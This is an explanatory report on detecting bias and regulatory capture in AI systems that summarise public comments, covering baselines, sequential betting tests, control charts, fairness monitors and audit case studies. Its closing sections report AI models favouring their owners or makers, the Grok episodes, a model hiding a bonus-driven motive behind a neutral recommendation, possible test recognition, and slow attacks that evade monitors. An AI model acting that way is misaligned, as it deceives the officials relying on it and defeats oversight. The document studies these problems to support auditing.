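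*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports discouraging results for using language models in place of panels, which are slow and expensive. No general-purpose model's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.4 on any of the four measures. On the overall average, a small model the researchers trained for the job reached about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model did better at ranking whole systems, putting five summarisers in roughly the order that people did, with a rank correlation of 0.70, though five is a small number to rank. An agency might use such a model to compare two versions of its sorter but shouldn't trust it to judge a single summary.

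These correlations are hard to interpret because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary. If two people with the same opinion would often rate a summary differently, no model could score very highly. Several panel members should therefore read the same comments, so that the agency knows how much honest readers tend to disagree before it calls a departure from the panel a bias.

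### The system's own past behaviour

The easiest baseline to obtain is the system's own record, which the agency already holds. Using it also lets the agency put off deciding what a fair summary would be. This baseline works well for detecting a sudden change like the March update in the first refinery case. It can't reveal a bias that was there from the first day, and it will miss a gradual one if the baseline moves with the system. If the monitor compares each month with the month before, and industry's share of the summaries rises by half a percentage point each time, no single change looks alarming, but industry gains 12 points in two years. Comparing every month with the same early period would catch this.

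The comments also change over time. To account for this, the agency can run the old version of the system on the new comments. If the February version devotes 20 per cent of its summary of April's comments to industry and the current version devotes 35 per cent, better letters from refiners can't explain the difference, because both versions summarized the same letters. The agency should run each version several times, since the answers vary, and its contract must require the vendor to keep old versions available.

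Harmless changes also affect a model's outputs. Najera and colleagues phrased the same instruction in five ways, and GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into between 196 and 288 themes, depending on the phrasing. They ran each phrasing once, so part of this spread may be ordinary variation between runs. They also warn that companies regularly update their models, which may change how the models behave.

An improvement to the system could also trigger an alarm. Suppose the system neglects comments in the middle of the pile, and the agency corrects this by summarising in stages. Any group with most of its comments in the middle would immediately be better represented in the summary. A comparison with the past record would show a real shift, even though the change made the system better.

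### Agreement among different models

Models from other companies can provide a baseline when an agency has no history to use and can't afford a panel. Najera and colleagues tested models on comments about a 2016 US Department of Agriculture proposal on what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. Each model judged whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and named its main argument. The models were 93 to 96 per cent accurate on average at identifying support or opposition, measured against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand.

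The four models hardly ever agreed on the arguments. All four chose the same theme for only 18 comments, or 1.4 per cent. They chose three or four different themes for 78 per cent of the comments, even after the researchers used software to merge labels with similar meanings.

A convenience store worker commented that requiring a minimum stock of perishable food would lead to waste. One model labelled the comment "inventory waste", another "small store burden" and two "small business impact". All three labels are reasonable, but officials might respond to the first by loosening the rules for perishable food and to the others by exempting small shops. All four models would get full marks on a test that checked only whether they recognised that the comment opposed the rule.

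The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up. Full agreement rose to 29.9 per cent, and the share of comments with three or four themes fell to 12.4 per cent. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses differences of interpretation without resolving them. They would keep every model's label and have people read the comments on which the models differ. Their evidence comes from one rather technical set of comments, and the pattern might be different for a more heated subject.

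If models disagree this often when nobody has captured them, disagreement alone can't be a sign of capture, but disagreement that leans one way might be. Suppose the agency's system and the comparison models differ on 300 of the comments about flares. If the system's label is more favorable to industry in 150 of them and less favorable in the other 150, the system probably just interprets comments differently. If its label is more favorable in 240, the auditors should look into it.

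Agreement among models is weaker evidence, because models can share a bias. All the models tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* represented self-described minority opinions less well. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Anthropic's Claude models also both represented left-of-centre speakers better, so comparing Phi-4 with Claude would not have revealed that bias.

### Why a measured bias is not yet capture

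Nothing in the parliamentary research suggests that a left-of-centre party, or anyone else, arranged that tilt in the summaries. Cunningham and colleagues attributed the biases that remained after their fixes to the models' training data and to the shortage of text in some languages.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a standard of proof for capture. To show that an industry has captured a regulator, a researcher must first state what the public interest was, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry benefited isn't enough, because the benefit could also come from a mistake,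 a coincidence, drift within the agency, or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit firms as well.

They think scholars often conclude that an agency was captured without checking what it did. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. The older the commission grew, he wrote, the more it would see things as the railways did. People have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. But Olney was making a prediction, and his letter contains no evidence of what the commission later did.

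A monitor can make the opposite mistake, because it measures who gained but not whether anyone tried to. Stigler recommended this approach, inferring a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some. Similarly, every summary gives some people more space than others, so a monitor that compares enough groups will always find one that came out ahead.

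The agency itself has to define the first part of the standard, the public interest, because statistics can't. Using a monitor forces the agency to be specific. "Industry's share of the summary should match its share of the distinct arguments" is specific enough for people to dispute and a monitor to check, whereas "the summary should be fair" is too vague to test.

Statistics help most with the second part. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter (2014) points out that a correlation between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes may have other causes. The agency may be representing people properly, it may have good reasons to give some firms more weight, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. The methods he examines all rely on observation, because researchers can't rerun history under different conditions. An agency, however,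 can rerun its comment sorter, changing only the letterhead or restoring only the February version, and so show that the March update caused the change in the outputs.

The auditors would also need the log of what officials read and changed to show that the biased outputs affected the rule.

Statistics offer only leads on the third part, deliberate action by the industry. They can show when the bias began and who gained from it, so auditors know whose emails and which maintenance records to read first. In the original refinery case, the proof was an email from a consultant on the refiners' payroll. If a developer had trained a hidden loyalty into the model, the agency's files might contain no such email, and the auditors might never prove more than a bias.

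Carpenter and Moss accept that a standard this high will miss some real capture. They think false accusations are the more common problem, and they write partly against people who use loose claims of capture to argue for abolishing regulation. But an agency with a biased comment sorter needs to repair it, whoever caused the bias. The monitor's alarm should therefore report only what the monitor measured, for example that comments on a refiners' letterhead did better than identical comments from residents. The auditors should decide whether to call it capture.

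The size of the bias also matters. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread. By analogy, a sorter slightly biased towards refiners might still serve residents better than a pile of 10,000 letters that nobody has time to read. A yes-or-no alarm would hide that difference, so the monitor should report the size of the bias.

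### Whether any baseline is neutral

A critic could still object that no baseline is politically neutral. Counting people favours groups with many members, and counting arguments favours groups with good lawyers. Using the system's past behaviour favours whoever did well before. A panel favours the outlook of its members, and agreement among models favours any outlook the AI companies share.

Even the matched-pair test rests on the political judgement that a refiner and a resident who write the same letter deserve the same treatment. Someone could reasonably think that residents should count for more because they breathe the soot, or that refiners should because they know more about the equipment.

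The critic is right about this. Najera and colleagues decline to say how a model should organise comments because they think no single way is correct. But if an agency refuses to choose a baseline, its AI system will still divide up the space in the summary somehow, and nobody will have agreed to the division or even know what it is.

The usual reply is that the agency can make the choice openly and before it knows the result. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, which discusses software for large online debates, Grossi (2026) concedes that questions such as what counts as inclusion have no unique answer, but argues that stating the answers explicitly is the only way to build confidence in the technology. Carpenter and Moss similarly don't choose between defining the public interest by what democratic majorities repeatedly support and defining it by economic calculations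 of welfare, but they insist that researchers state and defend whichever definition they use.

The law could provide a baseline. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that the public interest could be read from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld when challenged. If the statute behind the flares rule put health first, the agency could announce that the summary would include every distinct health objection, however few people raised it. But most statutes give no such guidance on summarising comments, so agencies would have to fill in much of the baseline themselves, and a government could define neutrality to suit itself.

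Before the comment period opens, the agency could publish how it will treat duplicate letters, who will count the arguments, which groups it will compare and how large a gap will set off an alarm. This would prevent anyone from choosing a counting method after seeing the summary. Otherwise, the residents' lawyers would count people, the refiners' lawyers would count arguments, and both would have correct figures to support their case.

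Publishing the baseline early lets residents see the choice and fight it while the agency can still change it. But choosing early doesn't make the choice impartial. Refiners know they will have fewer people and better lawyers in every rulemaking, so they will push the agency to count arguments no matter when it decides. A published baseline is also easier to exploit.

The agency can also rely less on the most disputed counts. For the flares rule, it could report that industry sent 20 per cent of the comments, made 50 per cent of the arguments and received 50 per cent of the summary, and let readers judge. It could then raise the alarm only over results from matched pairs and reruns of the old version, since neither test requires agreement on how much space industry deserves.

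## How can a monitor tell a bias from chance?

A single run of the refinery test has about a 0.8 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest system, but repeated runs raise that chance. If the monitor runs the test weekly, on 200 new pairs each time, it will wrongly flag about a third of honest systems within a year. If it runs the test daily, it will wrongly flag about 95 per cent of them in the same period.

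### Why an ordinary test fails when checked every day

The monitor could instead add each day's pairs to a running total and test the total. False alarms then build up more slowly, because today's total is mostly yesterday's, but they don't stop. In n throws of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from n/2 by about half the square root of n. An ordinary test sets its threshold at a fixed multiple of that amount, and a running total will eventually cross any such threshold by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test is therefore certain to get a false alarm.

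The agency could test only once, on a date chosen in advance, but if it picks December and the biased update arrives in March, officials will read slanted summaries for nine months. It could instead test often and make each test stricter than the last. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compares repeated testing with and without this correction on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. Repeating an ordinary test without correction sometimes found a bias fastest, but only where it also flagged fair models more than half the time. Halving the allowed rate of false alarms with each new batch of data fixed this problem but made the test slow to detect bias, because by the tenth batch a test that started from an allowance of 1 per cent has only about 1 in 100,000 left.

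### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues recommend a different kind of test. In it, a sceptic starts with $1 and bets on one pair after another that the system favours refiners. The odds are fair, so she can't expect to gain if the system is unbiased. If she turns her $1 into $100, either she was very lucky or the system is biased.

A monitor can keep a score in the same way. The score starts at 1. Before each pair, the monitor chooses a stake, λ, between 0 and 1. It multiplies the score by 1 + λ if the refiners' version does better and by 1 − λ if the residents' version does better. If the system treats both versions alike, the score stays the same. The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the risk of a false alarm that the agency will accept. If α is 1 per cent, the threshold is 100.

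The guarantee comes from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For a score that starts at 1, can't go below zero and has no tendency to rise on average when the system is honest, Ville's inequality states that

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The limit covers the whole life of the test, however often anyone looks at the score. Suppose the sceptic stops as soon as she has $100. Fair bets keep her average wealth at the $1 she started with, whenever she decides to stop. If she reached $100 against more than one honest system in a hundred, those wins alone would raise the average above $1.

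The monitor must choose each stake before it sees the result. When the system is honest, each split pair must also be equally likely to go either way, whatever happened before. Giving the system the two versions in random order helps to ensure this.

Suppose the monitor uses a stake of 0.2, so it multiplies the score by 1.2 when a split pair favours the refiners and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If the system favours the refiners in 60 per cent of split pairs, a typical run of ten has six wins and four losses, which multiply the score by about 1.22. After 23 such runs, about 230 split pairs, the score passes 100. With an honest system, a typical run of ten has five wins and five losses, and the score falls by about 18 per cent.

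A weaker lean takes much longer to detect. If the system favours the refiners 55 per cent of the time, the best stake is 0.1, with factors of 1.1 and 0.9. Eleven wins and nine losses then multiply the score by about 1.105, and the alarm takes about 920 split pairs. Halving the lean quadruples the wait, which is roughly the rule that Chugg and colleagues prove for their test. Only one pair in five was split in the refinery case, so detecting the stronger and weaker leans takes about 1,150 and 4,600 matched pairs respectively, and the sorter has to process two comments for each pair.

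With the wrong stake, the test can miss a real bias. If the monitor keeps the factors of 1.2 and 0.8 when the real lean is 55 per cent, eleven wins and nine losses multiply the score by 0.997, so the score typically drifts down and may never reach 100. Since nobody knows the lean in advance, Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after every result, up to 0.5. The stake can also go negative, which is a bet that the system favours the residents.

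A test that allows checking at any time is less sensitive than one planned for a single check. In the refinery case, 30 of the 40 split pairs favoured the refiners, easily enough for an alarm in a single planned test. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the same 40 pairs give a score of only about 25. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5, the best choice for a lean that strong, would give about 190, but whoever set up the monitor would have had to guess them beforehand. An agency that will test only once should use the ordinary test.

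Given enough pairs, a betting test will also detect leans too small to matter. The agency can avoid this by declaring a tolerance. Chugg and colleagues allow for one by keeping two scores, one for each direction, and raising an alarm when either reaches 2/α. If the agency tolerates up to 52 per cent of split pairs favouring one side, a 60 per cent lean takes about 410 split pairs to detect.

The method also works on real comments. The monitor can repeatedly draw one refiner's comment and one resident's at random and check whether the system dropped either before writing the summary. If the system drops 20 per cent of refiners' comments and 35 per cent of residents', a monitor with a well-chosen stake needs about 165 pairs to reach 100. Luck is then an unlikely explanation, but the system may have dropped the residents' comments because they were duplicates.

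The sample doesn't have to be uniform, either. Suppose human readers check three times as many comments in the weeks after an update as in other weeks. The monitor can give each of those comments a third of the usual weight, so that those weeks don't count for more than the others. Chugg and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on the insurance data, sampling some regions more than others. The test took longer to find the bias but stayed within its limit on false alarms.

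In their other experiments, the betting test also kept false alarms within the limit, and at any given rate of false alarms it nearly always found the bias first. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. There, the test that halved its allowance with each batch exceeded its limit on false alarms because, unlike the betting test, it assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter.

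If the money for testing runs out before the score reaches 100, the monitor may make one last random draw. With a score of 40, for example, it could raise the alarm with 40 per cent probability and still stay within the 1 per cent limit. This is mathematically sound, but an agency would have trouble explaining to a minister or a judge that it suspended a system because of a random draw.

### The cost of watching many interests

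So far the monitor has tested only one interest, but an agency that buys equipment might need to watch 200 suppliers. If each supplier has its own score, and an alarm goes off when that score reaches 100, chance alone could produce up to two false alarms on average.

The simplest correction divides the 1 per cent among the 200 interests, so each score must reach 20,000. For a 60 per cent lean, this raises the wait from about 230 split pairs to about 490. The score grows by multiplication, so once it has reached 100, it takes only about 260 more pairs to grow another 200-fold.

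But every interest needs its own pairs. By the time one supplier's score reaches 20,000, the monitor will have collected about 98,000 split pairs across all 200 suppliers. If one pair in five is split, that takes 490,000 matched pairs, so the watched system has to process nearly a million documents. This may be practical for a program that sorts short comments, but probably not for one that reads whole tenders.

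An agency that already suspects certain interests can divide the 1 per cent allowance unequally. Suppose it reserves half for the five largest suppliers and spreads the rest over the other 195. The threshold is then 1,000 for each of the five and 39,000 for each of the others. Detecting a 60 per cent lean takes about 340 split pairs for a large supplier and 525 for a small one. The agency must settle the division before testing starts, because otherwise it could move the allowance to whichever supplier happened to be ahead.

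False-discovery methods detect more biases than the simple correction but give a weaker guarantee. The simple correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. A false-discovery method limits the average share of the flagged interests that the system doesn't really favour, for example to 10 per cent. With that limit, a version for betting scores ranks the 200 scores and flags the longest list on which every score is at least 2,000 divided by the length of the list. A list of one needs a score of 2,000, but each score on a list of five needs to be only 400, and each score on a list of 20 only 100.

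With an allowance of 10 per cent, the simple correction would require 2,000 from every interest. The false-discovery method therefore has no advantage if the system favours a single supplier, which is perhaps the most obvious form of capture. It helps when an update favours many suppliers at once, or when an audit office screens 200 systems and wants a list that is mostly right. Its limit applies to the list as a whole, so it doesn't mean that any one supplier on the list has a 90 per cent chance of being a true case.

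### Testing for a change from past behaviour

A betting score reacts slowly to a change in a system that has long been honest. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, 500 split pairs from an honest sorter typically bring the score down to about 1/27,000. If the March update then introduces a 60 per cent lean, the score first has to climb back to 1, and the alarm takes about 735 pairs to sound instead of 230.

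The monitor could restart the score at 1 after every update, but each restart brings another 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. With twelve updates a year, the yearly risk would be about 11 per cent. Zhou and colleagues instead use an older idea from quality control and divide the initial stake among many possible starting dates. If each week of the year gets 1/52 of the stake, the part that starts in the week of the update has lost nothing beforehand. That part must grow 5,200-fold to raise the alarm alone, which takes about 425 pairs.

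Other tests compare the system directly with an earlier version. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one for companies that keep training their own models and for regulators that have certified a model and want to know whether the deployed one still behaves the same way. Their test sends each prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from past ratings how the two versions differ, then bets on the next batch. If the versions behave alike, its bets can't gain on average, so Ville's inequality applies here too.

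The researchers took three small open models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, and trained away their safety behaviour, saving ten altered copies of each. They set α at 5 per cent. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered copies of Meta's Llama 3 almost 80 per cent of the time. When it compared a model with itself, it raised false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time.

They also retrained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks. All five versions became more toxic on average, and the test detected every one when its tolerance was low. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less. A harmless-looking update to a comment sorter could similarly change whom it favours unintentionally.

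A tolerance matters more here than in a matched-pair test, because almost any update changes something. Richter and colleagues set one by measuring how much Llama 3's translations changed when they added worked examples to its prompt. A different, multilingual model exceeded that tolerance in nearly every run after 100 samples. The refinery agency could set its own tolerance by rewording the February version's instructions and measuring how much industry's share of the summary changes.

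Richter and colleagues warn that they did not design the test for narrow changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare input triggers. If the March update affected only comments about one refinery, a general sample of comments would contain too few of them to move the ratings. The agency also needs a program that can rate the behaviour in question. Programs that rate toxicity already existed, but one that rates favouritism towards refiners would have to be built first. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and are far smaller than the ones agencies now buy, so the detection rates are mostly of historical interest, although the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the size of the model.

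Factories have used control charts to spot changes since the 1920s. A chart tracks a measurement over time, with limits set above and below its usual average, often at three standard deviations. A point outside the limits raises an alarm. If the measurements follow a bell curve, an unbiased process crosses three-deviation limits about once in 370 points. A daily chart would therefore give about one false alarm a year, whereas a betting score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever giving one.

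In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) adapted the method to groups of AI agents that learn from one another. They simulated five agents, each running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with its own memory. The agents questioned each other about 50 facts, ten of which changed from time to time. At each step, the researchers reduced the differences among the agents' answers to a single number and plotted it.

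A chart with fixed limits, set from steps 100 to 300, soon gave repeated false alarms because the agents were learning and their answers moved away from the early average. A second chart, which recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps, mostly avoided this. From step 400, one agent gave planted answers to the others' questions. The second chart showed the change at once when the agent switched quickly, but mostly missed it when the agent switched gradually enough, because the limits moved along with the measurements. After the gradual switch, the other agents ended up less accurate.

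Helm and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an adaptive chart can always miss a slow enough change. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all honest learning and catch every slow attack. The proof assumes that honest measurements are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. This wasn't true in their own simulation, but they expect the result to hold under weaker assumptions.

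The dilemma is less severe for a comment sorter than for a group of learning agents. A sorter that doesn't learn between updates changes only when someone changes it, so the agency can catch even a gradual bias by running the first version on new comments and comparing the results with the current version's. This comparison is harder for agents with memories, because an old copy would lack what the current one has legitimately learned.

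A system that was biased from its first day passes all these comparisons, and a control chart might even raise an alarm when someone removed the bias. Zhou and colleagues' audit can catch such a system because it compares performance with a fixed target instead of with the past. The auditor states how well the system should do for every sizeable group of cases, then looks for a group where it does worse. After each result, the auditor may stop or freely choose the next case. Each choice is a bet that the system does worse than the target on that kind of case, and a high enough score from these bets shows that such a group exists.

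One test used an automated auditor to check a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across categories. With a target of 83 per cent agreement, the auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In a separate test on science questions, an auditor that knew where the model was weak needed only about 15 to 25 answers to prove it.

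For the refinery sorter, the target might be to mark at least 90 per cent of the objections that human readers consider serious. An auditor could start by checking objections from all residents, notice more misses among those who live near one plant, and use the remaining checks there. But an accuracy target doesn't test for favouritism. A sorter could favour the refiners and still pass, by catching all of their serious objections and 91 per cent of the residents', while one that missed a fifth of everyone's would fail despite treating them equally.

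Zhou and colleagues also show that a pass can mean little. Their method lets an auditor pass a system only after a set number of checks because, as they prove, no valid test can usefully reach that verdict sooner. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weakness, and these verdicts were correct in the narrow sense that the auditors had found nothing.

### Monitors that estimate fairness as a system runs

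Some monitors estimate how biased a system is instead of only raising an alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that watches a bank's lending decisions. After each decision, it gives a range for the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan, with a confidence level. The range narrows as decisions accumulate, and each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's tests.

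In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) distinguish two guarantees that can apply to the range a monitor reports. A pointwise guarantee means that on any given day the range has, say, a 99 per cent chance of containing the true value. A uniform guarantee means there is a 99 per cent chance that the range is right on every day, however long the monitor runs. Over a year of daily reports, a monitor with only the pointwise guarantee could be wrong on three or four days on average. They note that if it runs forever, it is almost certain to be wrong at least once. An agency that wants an alarm whenever the range excludes zero therefore needs the uniform guarantee, although this makes the ranges wider.

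For both promises, Henzinger and colleagues assume that the watched system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next event depends only on the current state, and that those chances stay fixed. If the monitor can observe only part of the state, such as an applicant's group but not their credit score, the system must also have run long enough for its overall frequencies to settle. Someone must also know a limit on its mixing time, which is roughly how long the effect of its starting point takes to fade.

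The refinery sorter would violate several of these assumptions. The March update changes the underlying probabilities. Comments also arrive in waves, with perhaps 5,000 copies of one letter on the day a campaign group emails its members, so the frequencies may not settle before the comment period closes. The agency could start a new estimate after each update, but it would have to guess the mixing time. Matched pairs avoid most of these problems because the monitor controls what the system reads and when.

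Cano and colleagues show that a monitor can't avoid making some assumptions. In their simplified model, each decision is a coin toss, and the coin may change between tosses. A monitor can always report the share of heads so far. But suppose the coins land tails until some unknown date and heads from then on. However many tails the monitor sees, it can't know whether that date will ever come, so it can't estimate the long-run share of heads. Likewise, a clean record up to February doesn't guarantee a clean record in March.

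Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany took a more practical approach in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). Their monitor, written in the monitoring language RTLola, compares groups as decisions arrive and raises an alarm when the gap passes a fixed threshold. To prevent early alarms, the monitor starts with imaginary cases. With 24 of them, half successful, a group whose first four real applicants all fail has an estimated success rate of 43 per cent instead of zero.

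In a simulated company that hired 50 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the monitor began raising constant alarms after about 85 time steps. It raised none when the company hired both at 50 per cent. The researchers also ran it on real records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. Data on who had reoffended became available only after two years, but the monitor then detected a gap between Black and white defendants in less than a month.

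There is no formula for choosing the threshold or the number of imaginary cases. Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing them by simulation, and their results show how much the choice matters. They compared a method that hands out university places at random with one that tries to equalise men's and women's acceptance rates. With 80 imaginary cases, the random method set off 187 times as many alarms as the equalising one, but with 30 it set off only about six times as many.

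The group's newer tool, *FairMon*, is among the closest things to a working monitor of large-scale public records. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) connected it to the EU's database of moderation decisions, where large online platforms must file a statement of reasons each time they restrict content. The tool plots chosen figures as the records come in and marks each breach of a threshold in red. The volume of records is a practical problem. Fetching 5.5 million records from a single day took almost two hours, but filtering them before download cut the time by 93 per cent.

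The researchers examined the Google Play Store's decisions for December 2025. Software made more than 90 per cent of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the figure often fell below 80 per cent on weekdays but came close to 100 per cent at weekends. The researchers suggest that a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages could explain such differences.

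A monitor with a threshold of ten percentage points would have raised many alarms on weekdays and few at weekends, although the records contain no evidence that anyone meant to treat German speakers differently. FairMon also does not limit how often chance alone triggers an alarm. A betting score could, and it needs only the same stream of decisions. Because the database is public, a university or a campaign group could run the test without asking the platforms for access.

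## What have audits of AI systems caught and missed?

Some of the clearest cases of an AI system favouring its owner involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. Users, not auditors, found these cases by asking Grok questions and posting screenshots of the answers.

### Grok and its owner

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's answers had become guarded about Musk and Donald Trump, whom earlier answers had named as leading sources of misinformation on X. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports that when users asked about this, Grok's answers described an instruction to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

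xAI removed the instruction, but Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. Whatever the cause, an agency that deletes a biased instruction can't assume that the bias has gone. It has to ask the old questions again.

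The change in May was much cruder. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an xAI employee altered Grok's instructions, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and video games. The conspiracy theory echoes Musk's own posts. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and it replied about attacks on white farmers. Users and a New York Times reporter documented the pattern the same day, and it had stopped by the next day. xAI took nearly two days to explain. It said the employee had bypassed its review process but did not name the employee.

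A monitor that counted how often Grok mentioned South Africa in reply to unrelated questions could have raised an alarm within minutes. But Golbeck suspected that Grok mentioned the topic far more often than intended because whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake. If Grok had mentioned it only in answers about South Africa, users would have needed a record of earlier answers to see the change.

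xAI then began publishing Grok's instructions and promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing the instructions didn't help with the next episode. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this two days after the release by asking for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

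Willison found no mention of Musk in Grok's instructions. He guessed that Grok knew Musk owned xAI and so turned to his views when someone asked for an opinion. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

A monitor would have learned very little from Grok's final answers. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides. The evidence was in the list of searches that Grok displayed on screen. One logged search can be more useful to a monitor than hundreds of answers, so an agency should log what its system looks up.

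These episodes are weak evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The February instruction had obvious beneficiaries, but outsiders can't check xAI's account of whose idea it was. Willison thought the July behaviour was probably unintended. Even so, a monitor could reasonably have flagged all three.

Grok's users also had an advantage that an agency wouldn't have, because many people read its answers in public and can compare them. The refinery agency's summary might have a dozen readers, none of whom sees what the system would have written a month earlier. Even with Grok's large audience, another faulty update in July 2025 stayed live for 16 hours, according to a public statement from xAI that NDTV reported, and a comment sorter could finish an entire consultation in that time.

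### Favouritism that no single answer reveals

Smaller biases don't show up in screenshots. Finke and Casper preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other language models rated each answer from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness.

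Some companies had worse scandals, and some models treat every company more favourably, so the researchers adjusted for the model, the story, the request and the judge. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker than other companies. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no favouritism, the score was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. On the judges' five-point scale, that is about 0.6 of a point for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. All four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

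After reading a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's views, Grok 4.3 gave one of the most extreme answers. It advised the user to change nothing, and its reason was that xAI had detected and fixed the quirk. Outsiders had publicly reported the problem four days before xAI's statement.

Finke and Casper point out that nobody could detect such a bias through normal use. They can't say what caused it. A company might have trained it in deliberately, or it might come from training data that included employees' flattering descriptions of their employer. At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial. That may be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

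Telling a model who made it can change its preferences. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models true and false identities and asked them to compare AI companies and their chief executives. The models preferred whichever company they were told had made them, and the false identities shifted preferences by more than one standard deviation. A test copy whose instructions omit the line naming the developer might therefore treat everyone alike while the live system favours its maker.

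Other favouritism is much weaker and doesn't appear in every model. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work, by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 per cent higher when the post it was reading tagged Anthropic, its developer. Two OpenAI models showed no such shift for OpenAI. The comparison used 21,000 answers from each model, far more than an agency would usually collect to check one question.

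In government, favouring a superior may do more harm than favouring a developer. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to keep funding a project. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to clear that target, and in others it would miss by $30,000 unless it cut spending. So and Imas used two sentences in the instructions to set whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They also told every model to be objective.

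When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 per cent of the budget, or about $6,000 from a $75,000 research programme. Models that reported to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3 per cent. Some extra cuts could be sensible for a company about to miss a target, which is why So and Imas treat only the difference of 3.8 percentage points as evidence of loyalty.

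That evidence is borderline. Even with 5,757 trials, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the chief executive's favour about 6.5 per cent of the time. If the real difference is 3.8 points, a study would need nearly three times as many trials to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent level. Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor combined gave a clearer result, but the researchers did not adjust for the number of tests they ran.

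Two other checks make loyalty a more plausible explanation. The models showed no such effect when the decision concerned equipment that didn't count against operating income. In a follow-up, the extra cut was 12.2 per cent when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and 4.2 per cent when it belonged to another executive. Five of the eight models in the main experiment showed a clear effect. However, the researchers had chosen the eight partly for how responsive they expected them to be, so this is weak evidence of how common the bias is.

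The explanations could also mislead. In one trial, the model calculated in its reasoning that cancelling the research would earn the chief executive the bonus, then wrote that the bonus shouldn't drive the decision. The recommendation it sent mentioned only the project's risks, so an official reading it would have seen an ordinary business argument.

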